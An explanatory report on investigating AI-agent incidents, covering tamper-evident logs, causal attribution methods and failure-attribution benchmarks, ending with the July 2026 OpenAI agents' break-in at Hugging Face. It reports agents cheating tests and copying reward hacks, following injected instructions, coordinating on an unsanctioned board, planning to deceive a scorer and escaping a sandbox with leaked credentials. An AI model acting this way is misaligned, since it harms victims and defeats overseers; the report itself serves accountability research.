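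Transluce's *Incident Investigations* page lists three more volunteer posts from October. One describes searches of historical newspapers, and another describes agents that analysed a jazz recording with code they had split across 42 web addresses. In both cases the model and the operator remain unknown. The third post describes agents that tried to get around website restrictions during public benchmark runs, and it identifies their models as members of the MiniMax, GLM and Grok families. A model's name doesn't identify the operator, since many organisations can run the same model.

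Web services hide much of the missing information. When an agent fetches a page through an archive, the target site's log shows the archive's address instead of the agent's. The public record includes the page and the time, but it doesn't identify an account with a model supplier or include any of the agent's written reasoning. The archive's private logs may show where the request came from, and the operator's transcripts could show which agent sent it and for what task. Investigators have to suspect the right operator before they can ask for those transcripts.

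## Protecting the record from loss and alteration

An operator that hands over its transcripts may also have the most to lose from them, so investigators need to know whether the record is complete and genuine. An entry can go wrong in four ways, and each needs its own safeguard.

| Failure | What it could look like in the valve case | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody captured the event | The procurement service stores no written reasoning | A recorder outside the agent's control that every message must pass through |
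| The entry was false from the start | The supplier's software quotes €50 but logs €40 | A second record of the same event, written by someone else |
| Someone deleted the entry | The €60 quote disappears from the supplier's log | Copies held elsewhere, which preserve the content, and sequence numbers, which expose the gap |
| Someone altered the entry later | €50 becomes €45 after the manufacturer complains | A hash chain or Merkle tree, with an outsider holding a recent code from it |

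### Hash chains

The fingerprint, or hash, that tied a payment to its order can also protect a whole log. A hash chain uses a hash function, H, to calculate the code for each entry from the entry itself and the previous code:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), event i)

Here h(0) is an agreed starting value. Suppose the supplier's log contains four quotes and someone later changes the second from €50 to €45. The codes below are invented, and real ones are much longer.

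| i | Event | Original code | Code after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Quote of €40 | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | Quote of €50, later changed to €45 | b204 | 19fa |
| 3 | Quote of €60 | 5d93 | e6c8 |
| 4 | Quote of €70 | 08af | 42b7 |

If the old codes are still in the log, anyone who recalculates them will find a mismatch at entry 2. A supplier that controls the whole log could also replace the codes, but the last one would then be 42b7 instead of 08af. A customer who had saved 08af would know that the log had changed, though not where. A hash chain therefore offers little protection against whoever keeps the log unless an outsider holds one of its codes.

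Long chains are also awkward to check. To prove that the second entry in a log of a million belongs there, the log's keeper has to supply every later entry, or at least a code for each.

### Merkle trees

A Merkle tree makes this proof much shorter. The software hashes each entry, then hashes the resulting codes together in pairs, and repeats the pairing until only one code is left. This code, called the root, changes if any entry changes.

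In a log of eight entries, someone who has entry 3 and the root needs only three more codes to check that the entry belongs:

1. the code for entry 4, to combine with the code for entry 3;
2. the joint code for entries 1 and 2, to combine with that result;
3. the joint code for entries 5 to 8, to combine with that result and give the root.

Each doubling of the log adds one step. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, a log of a million entries needs about 20 codes. At 32 bytes each, they take up 640 bytes.

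*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, defines a similar proof, called a consistency proof. It shows that an older version of a log forms the unchanged beginning of a newer one, so the log has only grown. For a log of a million entries, the proof needs at most 21 codes.

### Outside witnesses and Certificate Transparency

The keeper of a log can regularly sign a checkpoint, which contains the current root and the number of entries. This commits the keeper to everything in the log so far. However, a dishonest keeper could show customers one version of the log and investigators another, and both versions would pass the checks above.

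Independent organisations called witnesses address this problem. Each witness keeps a record of the last checkpoint it saw and signs a new one only after a consistency proof shows that earlier entries in the log have not been changed or removed. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015) describes adding the witnesses' joint signatures to an existing log server. In a later design, *Think Global, Act Local* (2020), the witnesses do not have to communicate with one another. Readers who accept only checkpoints with enough witness signatures are protected from the start, rather than having to discover the second version afterwards.

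Certificate Transparency is the best working precedent for public logs of this kind. Web browsers check that a site is genuine using certificates, which companies called certificate authorities issue. An authority could once issue a false certificate for a bank's website without the bank knowing. *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight* (McPherrin, 2025) explains that a team led by Google responded in 2013 with public logs of certificates. Browsers now generally reject a certificate unless it comes with proof that its issuer submitted it to such logs. More than a dozen log services exist, and one operator estimated that running a log costs about $10,000 a year.

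Certificate Transparency helps detect false certificates but does not stop anyone from issuing them. A bank can watch the logs and will recognise a certificate it never requested. A log could still show different versions of its record to different users, and Certificate Transparency does not yet fully solve this problem. Laurie and colleagues leave the remedy outside their standard and say that users must still trust each log.

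Applying the idea to AI agents is harder because their transcripts, unlike public certificates, are full of private data, and because no equivalent of a browser refuses actions that are missing from a log. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) is a general standard that extends the method from certificates to signed statements about any supply chain. But as of May 2026, the working group behind it had no draft for agents' tool calls, according to *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026).

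### Why an unaltered record can still be false

All of these methods show that a record has not changed since it was written, but not that it was true or complete in the first place.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, showed that a hash chain can pass its check even when the records were false from the moment they were written. They added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding agent, and made aider's software write false records as it ran. In 14 runs the software left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model had never produced. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

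Records can also lose material by accident. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sent several at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This fault and a similar one affected 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, and all 19 records looked orderly.

Careful reading is a poor substitute for an integrity check. Dai and colleagues made one subtle change to each of 115 records and asked readers to judge the altered and original versions separately. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Panels of three people did worse, flagging 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

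Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that no method of reading a log can establish that nothing is missing from it. Suppose a company claims that a person approved every email its agent sent in March. The agent may have sent only two emails, both approved, or it may also have sent a third without approval that the log omits. The log is identical in both cases, including its signatures and checkpoints, so nobody can tell from it which happened. Disproving the claim is easier, because one logged email without an approval is enough, provided the list of approvals is complete.

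The person who holds the signing key is another weak point. *NovaFabric*, an experimental system by Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026), seals the record of each agent run with a signature, a trusted timestamp and a Merkle tree. Seyedkazemi Ardebili acknowledges that a key holder can sign a false record and no later check will detect it. In tests, NovaFabric captured every expected model call and every call through a common tool protocol, but only 65% of all the kinds of evidence the test scenarios called for.

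### Records from more than one writer

Investigators can check whether a log is accurate and complete by comparing it with a record that the log's keeper did not write. Dai and colleagues made such a record by placing a recorder outside the agent's software to log every exchange with the model, every process that started and every file that changed. A program then compared the two accounts. Anything found only in the outside record had been omitted from the agent's log, and anything found only in the agent's log had been invented or changed later.

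In the strictest test, the researchers set the rules before the runs. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and did not flag invented content in any of the 84 unaltered records. It also exposed SWE-agent's accidental omissions. The researchers also gave a model the rules and asked it to write false entries that would pass. Of 100 entries, 35 passed, but a one-line repair halfway through stopped all 50 in the second half.

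An operator who runs the outside recorder could still tamper with its records, but these can be checked against the model supplier's copies. In this test, the two matched exactly for all 708 model calls. These results are strong, although the tasks were coding jobs of at most seven minutes and a single operator ran them.

Sequence numbers are a simpler way to detect lost messages. If a recorder numbers the messages on each channel, a log containing messages 1, 2, 3 and 5 has lost message 4. An event that never reached the recorder leaves no gap in the sequence, because it never received a number.

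The second record often already exists at the other end of an exchange. In an invented example from Zhao and colleagues, an agent's signed log lists three emails with attachments, while the company's mail gateway has four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped it, or a person may have used the account. The mismatch shows investigators where to look, but they need another record to find out who sent the fourth email.

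Figuera proposes making such records routine with a protocol called Sello. Each service an agent calls would sign a receipt, encrypt it so only the agent's owner could read it, and publish it in a log with outside witnesses. In the valve case, the supplier would have signed a receipt for each of the five price requests. Each receipt holds hashes of the request and the reply, so the manufacturer could use it to check the procurement service's log but not to read the quantities.

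Figuera acknowledges that an action involving no outside service produces no receipt, that a service could collude with the operator, and that services currently have no reason to take part. Large customers could give them a reason by requiring receipts in their contracts, much as browsers did for certificates.

### HANSARD's recorders

HANSARD, which Sardianos and colleagues proposed in August 2026, combines most of these remedies. The design starts from seven requirements. Three govern the findings that investigators draw about causes and responsibility, and the other four concern the record:

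- Recording takes place outside the agents' control.
- Investigators can prove that the record of each channel is complete as well as unaltered.
- Organisations can combine their records without exposing how their products work.
- The same record serves people who oversee the agents live and those who investigate later, and it includes any intervention by the overseers.

HANSARD would put recorders at five points: model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, memory writes, and task handoffs between agents. The recorders are not agents, so text with hidden instructions cannot steer them. They keep their signing keys in a protected part of the processor. Each recorder numbers the entries on every channel, links them in a hash chain, and continuously publishes roots to an outside log. If a number is missing, an alarm can go off as soon as the next entry arrives.

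Before the agents start work, the operator also signs and publishes a "readiness profile", which lists the channels it will record and those it knows it will not. This is useful and takes little effort. If the procurement service had declared that it would not store written reasoning, the manufacturer could have objected before signing the contract. If the service had promised to store the reasoning, it would have to explain why the reasoning was missing.

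The design remains untested, and Sardianos and colleagues leave open whether the overhead of recording at all five points would be acceptable for a busy system. The study by Dai and colleagues comes closest to testing it. Its recorder covered model calls and much of what tool calls do, but it did not separately record memory, delegation or messages between agents.

A recorder also misses anything that does not pass through it. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). An operator cannot list a channel it does not know about. Tool-call records might include the posts, but the posts might not be marked as messages to other agents.

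### Speed and storage

The cryptography takes little computing time or storage. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) measured a prototype that combines a hash chain, a Merkle tree and outside checkpoints. The prototype typically took 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. The slowest 1% of events took about 30 milliseconds, because the prototype sealed and signed a batch after every hundredth event. At those rates, a million events would need half a gigabyte of storage and nearly six minutes of computing, most of it for sealing and signing.

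The prototype publishes its checkpoints on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single company controls. More frequent checkpoints leave less time to alter recent entries unnoticed, but they cost more. Bindschaedler and colleagues used trial transactions and assumed fees to estimate the cost for 100,000 events at one per second.

| Events per checkpoint | Time between checkpoints | Cost on Ethereum's main network | Cost on a cheaper network built on top of it |
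|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

A blockchain is most useful when the parties have not agreed in advance on anyone they all trust. Companies that can agree on an auditor or a log service may find using one simpler and cheaper than a blockchain.

Keeping a full second record takes more space. The one Dai and colleagues built needs about 1.08 times as much space as the logs it checks, but in practice it took up 2.78 times as much because two of the agents rewrote their whole log at every step.

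Collecting records from many machines can be harder than sealing them. In a trial with 314 machines, NovaFabric's collection service lost nothing but handled at most 61.6 requests a second, and the slowest 1% of requests waited almost 27 seconds. Seyedkazemi Ardebili traced the limit to how the software queued its work, so better engineering could probably raise it.

Designers must also decide what happens when the recorder cannot keep up with the agent. NovaFabric drops events rather than delay the agent. That is reasonable for an agent that summarises documents, but an agent about to pay out €2.56 million should probably wait until its record is safely stored.

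### Disclosing part of a log

A Merkle tree lets an operator show an investigator one entry out of a million without revealing the others. Agent Flight Recorder also encrypts the content of each event with its own key, so an auditor who needs three events receives three keys. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that this limits disclosure only if the operator cooperates and nobody demands more. Each batch has a master key, and a court that obtained it could open every event in the batch.

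With partial disclosure, an operator might reveal only the entries that suit it. Proof that those entries are genuine does not show that they are the relevant ones. Agent Flight Recorder leaves each event's time, sequence number and tool name unencrypted, so an investigator could ask for a list of these details first and then decide which events to open.

Sometimes an operator must remove a password or other secret before sharing a record. NovaFabric adds a signed note recording the removal, so that the change does not look like tampering. In a test after a repair to its rules, it removed all 14 types of planted credentials and left nine harmless lookalikes in place.

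HANSARD would keep the published codes for years and the content for a shorter time. This takes little storage and limits how much private data is at risk, but if the content is lost, the codes can only confirm that a copy kept by someone else is genuine.

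## Working out causes from a sequence of events

A complete and genuine log shows what came before a harm, but not which of those events caused it. Investigators, like courts, usually start with the but-for test, under which an act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The test gives a sensible answer in the valve case, where the surcharge counts as a cause because the order would have stopped at 4,000 valves if the supplier had not imposed it.

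The but-for test gives a strange answer when more agents act than were needed to cause the harm. Suppose five agents, each run by a different travel firm, send heavy requests to a booking service at the same moment, and any three requests are enough to bring it down. If any one agent had sent nothing, the other four would still have caused the outage, so according to the test none of the five caused it.

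This is overdetermination, and groups of AI agents are prone to it because copies of one model often react to an event in the same way. Someone could also arrange it on purpose. Sardianos and colleagues use the term "attribution laundering" for spreading a harmful act across so many interchangeable agents that no single agent makes a difference.

### Causes that make no difference alone

Two computer scientists, Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, proposed a definition of "actual causation" that can handle the outage. An investigator first writes down how the facts depend on one another, in what they call structural equations. Here each of r₁ to r₅ is 1 if that agent sent its request and 0 if it did not, and D is 1 if the service goes down:

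D = 1 if r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₄ + r₅ ≥ 3, and 0 otherwise

The investigator may then change some of the other facts before applying the but-for test. Under the original definition, roughly, an act is a cause if, after some such change, the harm happens with the act but not without it. If agents 4 and 5 send nothing, the requests from agents 1, 2 and 3 still bring the service down, but those from agents 2 and 3 alone do not. Agent 1's request is therefore a cause, and so are the other four by the same reasoning.

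Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, compares the definition with a similar legal test, Richard Wright's NESS test, under which an act is a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set. Any three of the requests form a sufficient set.

Classifying each act as a cause or not a cause gives five firms little help in settling a disputed bill. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, therefore added a degree of responsibility, 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the act decisive. In the outage, k is 2, so each agent has a degree of 1/3. Chockler and Halpern give the example of an election won 11–0, where a voter becomes decisive only if five others switch sides and so has a degree of 1/6. If the result is 6–5, each winning voter is already decisive and has a degree of 1.

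These degrees are not shares of a whole, since the degrees of five agents at 1/3 each add up to 5/3. They also shrink as more agents join. If 50 agents had sent requests, k would be 47 and each agent's degree would be 1/48, even though each had done the same thing as before.

The Shapley value, from game theory, does divide up a total. Each participant's share is the average change its arrival makes, taken over every order in which the participants could join. The five agents are alike, so each gets 1/5. The difference between the measures matters more when the roles are unequal. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) gives an example with three players, in which players 1 and 3 can together bring about a result, and so can players 2 and 3. A measure modelled on the degree of responsibility gives all three 1/2, even though player 3 belongs to both pairs. If players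 1 and 2 cannot bring about the result together, the Shapley value gives player 3 two-thirds and the others one-sixth each. The Shapley value seems a better basis for dividing a loss, while the degree of responsibility is easier to compare between incidents.

Neither measure accounts for what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame does, by averaging the degree of responsibility over all the situations that were possible given what the actor knew. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) gives the example of ten marksmen who fire at a prisoner without knowing which of them has the only live bullet. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the rest have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. In the outage, an agent with no information about other requests would have a degree of blame near zero. An agent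 whose context showed that the other four were about to send requests would have a degree of blame of 1/3.

All these figures depend on the equation for D, which investigators of a real outage are not given. The figures also don't determine what is fair. Chockler reports that the degree of responsibility broadly matches how people allocate responsibility, but Sardianos and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which no formal measure consistently agreed with human judgement.

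### Rerunning the episode

Nobody can write an equation for what an AI agent will do, but investigators can run the agent again, which was impossible with the human traders in the 2010 Flash Crash. In a counterfactual replay, investigators rerun a recorded episode with one element changed to see whether the outcome changes. Because agents behave differently from run to run, investigators have to rerun the episode many times and compare rates of harm.

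Suppose a maintenance agent deleted a company's only backup after another agent left a note in a shared folder saying that the backup was out of date. Investigators restore the system to the moment before the maintenance agent read the note. They run the episode 50 times with the note and 50 times without it. The agent deletes the backup in 40 of the runs with the note, a rate of 0.8, and in 15 of the runs without it, a rate of 0.3. The difference is 0.5, and its standard error is:

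√(0.8 × 0.2/50 + 0.3 × 0.7/50) = √0.0074 ≈ 0.086

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 0.33 to 0.67, so the note clearly made deletion more likely. With only ten runs of each kind and the same rates, the standard error would be 0.19 and the interval would extend from 0.12 to 0.88.

These rates also help investigators judge whether the note caused the deletion in the original incident. About 80 of 100 runs with the note end in deletion, compared with about 30 of 100 without it. At most about 30 of those 80 deletions would have happened anyway, so the note caused at least about 50 of them, or 62.5%. If the reruns are faithful to the incident, the note probably caused the original deletion, but investigators cannot be certain.

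A successful rerun can also mislead when the rest of the run varies, because the agent might have succeeded on a second attempt without any correction. *CausalFlow* (2026) is open to this error because it treats a step as responsible if at least one of several corrected versions turns a failed run into a success. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, allow for this with a placebo. They restart the run in the same way but with the agent's original action, and subtract the success rate of those runs from that of the corrected runs.

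In one experiment, 13 AI models received the records of 62 failed tasks from a simulated online shop. Each model could replace one action, and the original agent then continued from that point five times. The highest-scoring model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo, although the differences between models were too uncertain to rank them. Canale and Soulis note that an effective repair need not be at the step where the trouble began, since a later correction can rescue a run that an early mistake put at risk.

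Another difficulty is that rerunning an episode from a given step makes the agent repeat every later decision too. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a support agent that looks up an order, follows hidden instructions in a customer's message and issues a refund it should have refused. If investigators rerun the episode from the harmless lookup, the agent may decide differently about the refund, and the lookup will seem to matter. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which a new choice still changes the outcome by more than chance would explain.

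This rule identifies a single step, so Shah uses Shapley values for failures that need two mistakes. In an artificial test with two equally important steps and one irrelevant step, the method gave the important steps 0.44 and 0.45 and the irrelevant one about zero. The true total was 0.91. The tests did not include tools with real side effects. Investigators would have to simulate those tools, since they cannot make a real payment 50 times.

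### What the other agents do in a rerun

When investigators imagine an incident without one agent's action, they have to decide how the other agents may respond. Suppose an agent wipes a server, and a standby agent would have wiped it if the first had not. If investigators let the standby react, it wipes the server anyway, so the first agent's action seems to have had no effect. If they assume the standby stays inactive, as it did in the actual incident, the server survives and the first agent's action was the cause.

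Both results are correct, but they serve different purposes. An operator should let the standby react to find out whether switching off the first agent would prevent another loss, while an investigator should hold the standby's behavior fixed to establish whose action wiped the server.

When investigators replay a changed version of the incident, an agent held to its recorded actions may reply to a message that nobody sent in that version. An agent that is free to react may make a request for which the log contains no reply. Investigators also need the original models, and a supplier may have changed or withdrawn one since the incident. Sardianos and colleagues recommend making no causal claim if investigators cannot estimate what the original model would have done.

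Even restoring the surrounding software can go wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. They used a fixed program in place of an AI model, so any difference would come from the restoration. The restored copies always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

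The snapshots had left out the current position in the computer's sequence of random numbers. When the researchers saved that too, every restored run matched the original. Reruns can therefore agree with each other without reproducing the incident. Investigators should also compare an unchanged rerun with the original record, step by step. In this experiment, checking only the task's final result would have missed the problem, because that result was always the same.

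### HANSARD's graded attribution

The HANSARD design would use reruns to produce three separate findings:

- The finding on causes lists the events that made a difference, and how many other agents investigators had to hold to their recorded inaction before each difference appeared. For the wiped server, that number is one.
- The finding on responsibility uses Shapley values to divide up the harm that removing all the agents would have prevented.
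- The finding on accountability follows the delegations from agents to principals, and considers what each principal could foresee and control.

For causes, Sardianos and colleagues use Halpern's later version of the definition, which lets investigators hold other events at their recorded values but not change them. This rules out the degree of responsibility, because k counts exactly the changes that the later version forbids. They add a measure called the synergy residual, ρ, which compares the effect of removing the whole group with the effects of removing its members one at a time:

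ρ = (v(whole group) − sum of v(each agent)) / v(whole group)

Here v is the drop in the probability of harm. In the booking outage, removing all five agents prevents the harm but removing any one alone changes nothing, so ρ = (1 − 0)/1 = 1. In a chain of three agents where any one could have stopped the harm, ρ = (1 − 3)/1 = −2. A value near 1 means that the combination of agents caused the harm.

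| Measure | Result for the booking outage |
|---|---|
| But-for test | No single request is a cause |
| Original Halpern-Pearl definition | Each request is a cause |
| Later version of the definition | No single request is a cause, but any three together are |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/3 for each agent |
| Shapley value | 1/5 for each agent |
| Synergy residual | 1 for the group |

An investigator who reported only the first row would clear all five firms. Reporting the residual as well prevents that, and spreading an act over more agents only raises it. However, the residual can also be high when nobody is hiding anything, because companies run spare agents for reliability. Sardianos and colleagues have not yet calibrated the measure, and they say nobody has studied how it behaves in mixed cases.

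If a search for a cause finds none, the report must state the limits of the search and must not treat the result as clearing anyone. This rule would be useful in any inquiry.

### Having a model find the mistake

Reruns are slow and require a working copy of the system, so many researchers have a language model read the transcript and name the agent and the step at fault. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which agents had to find the two US presidents' birthplaces that were farthest apart. A program correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu, but the next agent misread this as Quincy and Honolulu, and the mistake carried through to the final answer. The language model reading the transcript has to name the agent that misread the result, not the program or the agents that repeated the error.

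The Who&When benchmark of 2025 made finding the cause of a failure a standard test. It contains 184 failed tasks, each labeled with the agent responsible and the decisive step, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success. The 126 tasks from automatically assembled teams average 8.7 steps, and the 58 from hand-built systems average 51.6. In the paper that introduced the benchmark, the best scores were 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step.

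Scores have since risen a great deal. In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had a model map how each step used earlier ones and trace how errors spread. The model named the right agent in 72.3% of the tasks and the exact step in 52.7%. Long transcripts remain harder. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports 55.2% accuracy in identifying the step on the automatically assembled teams, but 29.3% on the hand-built systems.

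Better models account for part of the progress. In *CoLFA*, Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to run the simplest method from 2025, which gives a model the whole transcript at once. The model found the right step in 28.3% of all tasks, but in only two of the 58 longer ones, even though the researchers gave it the correct answers to the tasks.

| Test | Kind of failure | Exact-step score in 2026 | Reported by |
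|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Natural, mostly short | 52.7% | Deng and colleagues |
| Who&When Pro | One mistake deliberately inserted | 90.9% | Duan and colleagues |
| TraceElephant | Natural | 27.1% | Duan and colleagues |
| LongRCA | Long transcripts, 156 steps on average | 23.6% | Luo and colleagues |

The highest score in the table, on *Who&When Pro*, is the least relevant to a real incident. *Who&When Pro* creates failures by replaying a successful run up to some point and inserting one mistake, so its makers know where the mistake is. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a small program to compare the words and fragments of text in each step. The program found 90.9% of the inserted mistakes but only 27.1% of the natural ones in TraceElephant, perhaps because inserted mistakes stand out in their wording.

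Some scores also reflect where the labelled steps fall in the transcript. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tested rules that ignore the transcript's content. On Who&When, always naming the first step was right 16% of the time for the automatically assembled teams, and always naming the last was right 12% of the time for the hand-built systems. The original paper's 14.2% was therefore about as accurate as these rules, although some later methods have scored more than three times as high.

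In another set of 596 failures, replay confirmed only 66 cases with a decisive step, meaning one after which success was impossible. In most of the others, the agent had stopped too early, and the label marked where it stopped.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that reading a finished transcript is not enough to distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely accompanied it. This is a good reason not to accuse anyone based on a model's reading of a transcript. It is a weaker objection to using a model to choose which steps to rerun, since a wrong suggestion wastes only some computing time.

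### Testing whether one agent influenced another

Suppose a log shows that one agent read another's cheating code and then cheated too. The second agent might have cheated anyway, since both ran on the same model and had the same task and opportunity. To tell whether reading the code made a difference, a researcher has to control which agents see it.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied what causes reward hacking to emerge and spread in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code would fail it. Their instructions forbade them to write code tailored to the tests and told them to report any task they could not complete. In most of the experiments, they could also open a record of their teammates' work.

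In one experiment, Vaid varied how many cheats the record showed as accepted. Showing one accepted cheat instead of none raised the rate of cheating from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1. The calculation from the backup example implies that, among agents that cheated after seeing one accepted cheat, at least 54% of those running Luna and at least 90% of those running GPT-4.1 would not have cheated without it. The same log entry is therefore much stronger evidence of influence for GPT-4.1 than for Luna.

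Vaid also kept the cheat the same and changed only what the record said about it. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%, with 168 agents in each group. A log of a real incident could not isolate the effect of that line, because each agent sees only one version of the record. Many agents wrote that they had copied the cheat because the team had accepted it, but Vaid considers the experiments with labels better evidence than the agents' written reasoning.

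The results for larger networks are harder to interpret. Vaid planted one cheater in each network of 256 agents, and 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But after the first round, whether an agent saw a cheat depended on how its neighbours had behaved, so this comparison is closer to what an investigator could get from a log. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

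These rates may not hold for other systems. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases and never copied an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems with a single faulty test. An investigator could use the experiments as a reason to suspect imitation, but would still need reruns of the actual incident to estimate how much imitation contributed to it.

One experiment traced the first instances of cheating to a sentence in the instructions, which said that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated. When Vaid removed it, 4 of 68 agents with an empty team record cheated. In a real incident, investigators searching for the agent that cheated first would have missed this sentence, which was the most useful thing to fix.

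### Looking for missing constraints

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST), a method for finding problems of this kind. It treats an accident as a failure of control, in which nobody set or enforced a constraint that would have kept the system safe.

Analysts begin with the harm and the constraints that should have prevented it. They diagram who or what was supposed to control what, including managers and regulators as well as machines. For each part, they ask what it was responsible for, what information it had, and why its actions seemed reasonable at the time. They then look for weaknesses across the whole structure, such as poor communication or changes that nobody reviewed, and recommend improvements.

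In the booking outage, the relevant constraint was that the total load must stay within the service's capacity. A CAST analysis might find that the service limited each customer but not all customers together, that each firm had tested its agent alone, and that nobody was responsible for the combined load. The analysis would not need to establish which three of the five requests brought the service down, because a limit on the total load would prevent an overload from any combination of them.

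The case against looking for a culprit is old. Reason (1997) argued that familiar responses like "blame and train" may do little to prevent the next accident, but relieve anxiety by showing people that somebody is doing something. The Energy Institute's *Reporting, investigating and learning from incidents, accidents and events* (2026) notes that regulators in several countries want companies to do more to uncover underlying causes. Air accident investigators already look for such causes. For example, the NTSB listed the FAA's helicopter route first among the causes of the Washington collision.

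CAST also exposes a weakness of replay, which is that investigators can only test changes they think of and can make. They can easily delete an agent or a message from a recording, but they can't delete a manager's decision two years earlier to skip a joint load test, because the recording doesn't include it. An inquiry that relied on replay alone would keep identifying agents and messages as the causes.

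But an operator cannot use a list of organisational weaknesses to decide which of its thousand running agents to shut down tonight. A model could read the transcripts to narrow the search, and reruns could test the agents it identifies. The pump manufacturer also cannot use the list to work out how much of its €2.56 million to claim from the procurement service and how much from the supplier. Shapley values could at least give the two sides a starting point for negotiation. If an inquiry blames the whole system, companies that made avoidable mistakes may also receive too little blame to matter.

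CAST is most useful to someone who can change the rules, such as a regulator or the owner of the booking service. But after any accident analysts can think of dozens of missing constraints, and CAST does not measure how well each would have worked. Investigators could test a constraint by replaying the outage, for example 50 times with a limit on the total load and 50 times without one, leaving all five agents free to react. If the agents responded to the limit by resending their requests until the service failed, the owner would learn that a limit alone was not enough.

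## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI was running in a test of its models broke into Hugging Face. Three groups have since reconstructed the incident: Hugging Face, OpenAI, and a team from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. Each group worked mainly from different records, and none had a complete set.

### What the agents did

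OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. The agent submits a hidden piece of data, called a flag, to prove that it has succeeded. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no direct connection to the internet. OpenAI ran the models without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, to measure the most they could do.

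Some of the 898 tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, 198 of them have never been solved by any model. Agents with such tasks searched for ways to cheat, and on 8 July some began leaving messages for one another in an internal store of software packages that they could all reach. METR found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board by 13 July.

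Within hours, agents on the board had worked out the flags without solving the tasks. They could have passed by submitting those flags, but they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag the wrong way. OpenAI was not using such a scorer, but hundreds of agents spent days working on ways to deceive the one they expected. According to METR, they turned to Hugging Face mainly to find out how that scorer worked.

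On 10 July an agent came across valid Hugging Face credentials that anyone could see online, and shared them on the board. Early the next morning an agent got one of Hugging Face's servers to return internal data, and that afternoon another ran its own commands there. Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July. By then the agents had run code on 41 of the workers that process its datasets and copied four private code repositories.

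### Two halves of one investigation

Hugging Face noticed the break-in first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the whole intrusion. The company had a log of more than 17,000 events but could not identify the model. It thought the attacker was using either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight one. In both cases it wrongly assumed that somebody had set out to attack, though the truth was hard to guess from the victim's side.

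OpenAI saw the notice and contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had reached its data. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the case as one of the first documented cyberattacks driven by an AI agent. OpenAI's role became public the next day.

On 19 July, staff at OpenAI received an alert about unusual account activity. They traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents had been keeping files in somebody else's account at an outside storage service. The files included Hugging Face credentials. On 20 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again so that it could cancel them, and learned that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the break-in. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this exchange a favourite detail.

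The two companies then compared what else they had:

| Trace in both investigations | What it suggested | Why it was not enough alone |
|---|---|---|
| Two Hugging Face credentials | The agents held credentials that the intruder had taken | Credentials can pass from one intruder to another |
| The hostname of OpenAI's package store | Traffic in the break-in had some connection with OpenAI's network | An outsider could have broken into the store and used it as a relay |
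| The outside storage account | The agents and the intruder kept files in the same place | The account's login had been public, so anyone could have used it |

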